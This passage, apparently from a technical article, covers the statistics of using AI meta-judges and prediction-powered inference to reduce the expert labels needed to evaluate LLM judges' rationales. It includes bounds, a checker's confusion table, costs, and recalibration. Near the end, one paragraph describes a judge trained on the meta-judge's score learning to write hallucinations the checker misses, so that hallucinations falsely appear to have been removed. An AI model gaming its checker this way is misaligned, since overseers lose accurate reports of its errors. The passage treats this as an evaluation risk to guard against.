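Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on these savings in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They consider a judge that marks another model's answers as right or wrong. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the other model answers correctly, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than twice as many human labels used alone.

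For rationales, the condition is that the meta-judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are hallucinated rationales. Even if it caught every hallucination, at least half of its flags would then be wrong, because all its mistakes would be false alarms.

The made-up case narrowly misses the condition, because the meta-judge agrees with the experts on 86.7% of the rationales and only 83.3% are sound. Under a more general version of the bound, if the meta-judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the judge, the factor for tuned PPI is at most $2/\varepsilon$, which is 2.5 here. The actual factor is only 1.43.

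High agreement with the experts doesn't guarantee that a meta-judge saves any labels. A meta-judge that passed every rationale would agree with the experts 83.3% of the time and save none. The saving also shrinks as the judge improves. If only 5% of the judge's rationales were hallucinated, using the same meta-judge would be equivalent to having about 18% more expert labels, instead of 43%.

Dorner and colleagues also measured how much AI judges could reduce the number of human labels needed on two benchmarks. With yes-or-no judgments, the reduction stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The bound assumes that people label a uniform random sample, so stratified sampling might avoid it. But in the paper's tests with frontier models, adding prediction-powered inference (PPI) to stratified sampling also rarely gained more than a factor of two.

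Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested a software library for these methods on a benchmark where the judge's raw figure was about 13 points off. The methods removed the bias and produced intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone, equivalent to having 42% to 56% more human labels.

Kim's more optimistic example, in which 65 expert labels replace 200, assumes a $\rho^2$ of 0.70. For yes-or-no labels, the general bound implies that a meta-judge with that $\rho^2$ could make at most 60% as many mistakes as the judge. This seems easiest to achieve when checking is much easier than judging, for example when the meta-judge knows which error to look for.

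### What a checker costs and what it is worth

The visual-persuasion study has enough data to try these calculations on a real checker, GPT-6-astra. These are the full counts for the 300 rationales.

| | Majority of people: grounded | Majority of people: not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepted | 238 | 9 |
| Checker rejected | 33 | 20 |

People accepted 96% of the rationales that the checker passed, only modestly more than the 90.3% they accepted among all 300. The checker rejected 17.7% of the rationales, and people rejected 9.7%. The checker's sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 88% are close to those of the made-up meta-judge.

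The correction formula would have underestimated the rate here. On an earlier sample, the same checker had a sensitivity of 75.0% and a specificity of 85.3%. With those figures, the formula gives a corrected rate of 4.9%, about half the rate that people found, even though the checker's specificity differed by less than three points between the two samples.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* estimates that human rating costs $0.60 per rationale, compared with about $0.017 for the checker. The human figure assumes three crowd workers who each spend a minute at $12 an hour, but the actual raters were three of the paper's authors. Ratings by physicians or lawyers would cost far more.

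At these prices, the checker is poor value for someone who only wants to know the overall rate. Its $\rho^2$ is about 0.19, so running it on 10,000 rationales would add the equivalent of about 70 labels to a sample of 300. That would cost $170, while 70 more labels from crowd workers would cost $42. If each label instead took a physician eleven minutes at, say, $100 an hour, 70 labels would cost almost $1,300, and the checker would be much cheaper. Unlike a random sample, the checker can also serve as a first screen. Reviewers who read only the 53 rationales it rejected would find 20 of the 29 ungrounded ones.

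### When to recalibrate

A meta-judge's error rates apply to a particular judge, prompt and kind of material, so experts need to label a new sample when any of these changes.

Accuracy measured with one judge or meta-judge may not hold for a new one. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's specificity was 0.74 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 0.44 when it compared Claude with Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from at most 50 labels, so some of the difference may be noise. In the visual-persuasion study, changing the meta-judge to a newer model with revised instructions raised the average of sensitivity and specificity from 57% to 80%. The researchers validated the new version before using it.

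Suppose the made-up judge moves to a new domain with harder material and its hallucination rate rises to 40%, while the meta-judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The meta-judge will now flag 34%. With the old labels, plain PPI would give 31% and tuned PPI 24%, but the correction formula would give the correct 40%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. However, a meta-judge that checks drug doses well may check statutes badly, and if its error rates change, the formula also fails. New labels from the new domain avoid both problems.

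When the meta-judge's score is part of the training reward, the judge may learn to write hallucinations that the meta-judge misses, much as judges learned to repeat reasons when the reward counted matches. Suppose the true hallucination rate stays at 16.7% but the meta-judge's sensitivity falls from 0.70 to 0.35. The flagged rate drops from 20% to 14.2%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimate of 6.9%. The training would appear to have removed more than half of the hallucinations when it had removed none. Experts therefore have to label rationales that the judge wrote after the training, and those labels should not be used in any later training.

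A sample of 300 can detect a fall that large, but could easily miss a smaller one, such as from 0.70 to 0.60. The sample would contain only about 50 hallucinated rationales, so the estimate of sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 13 points.
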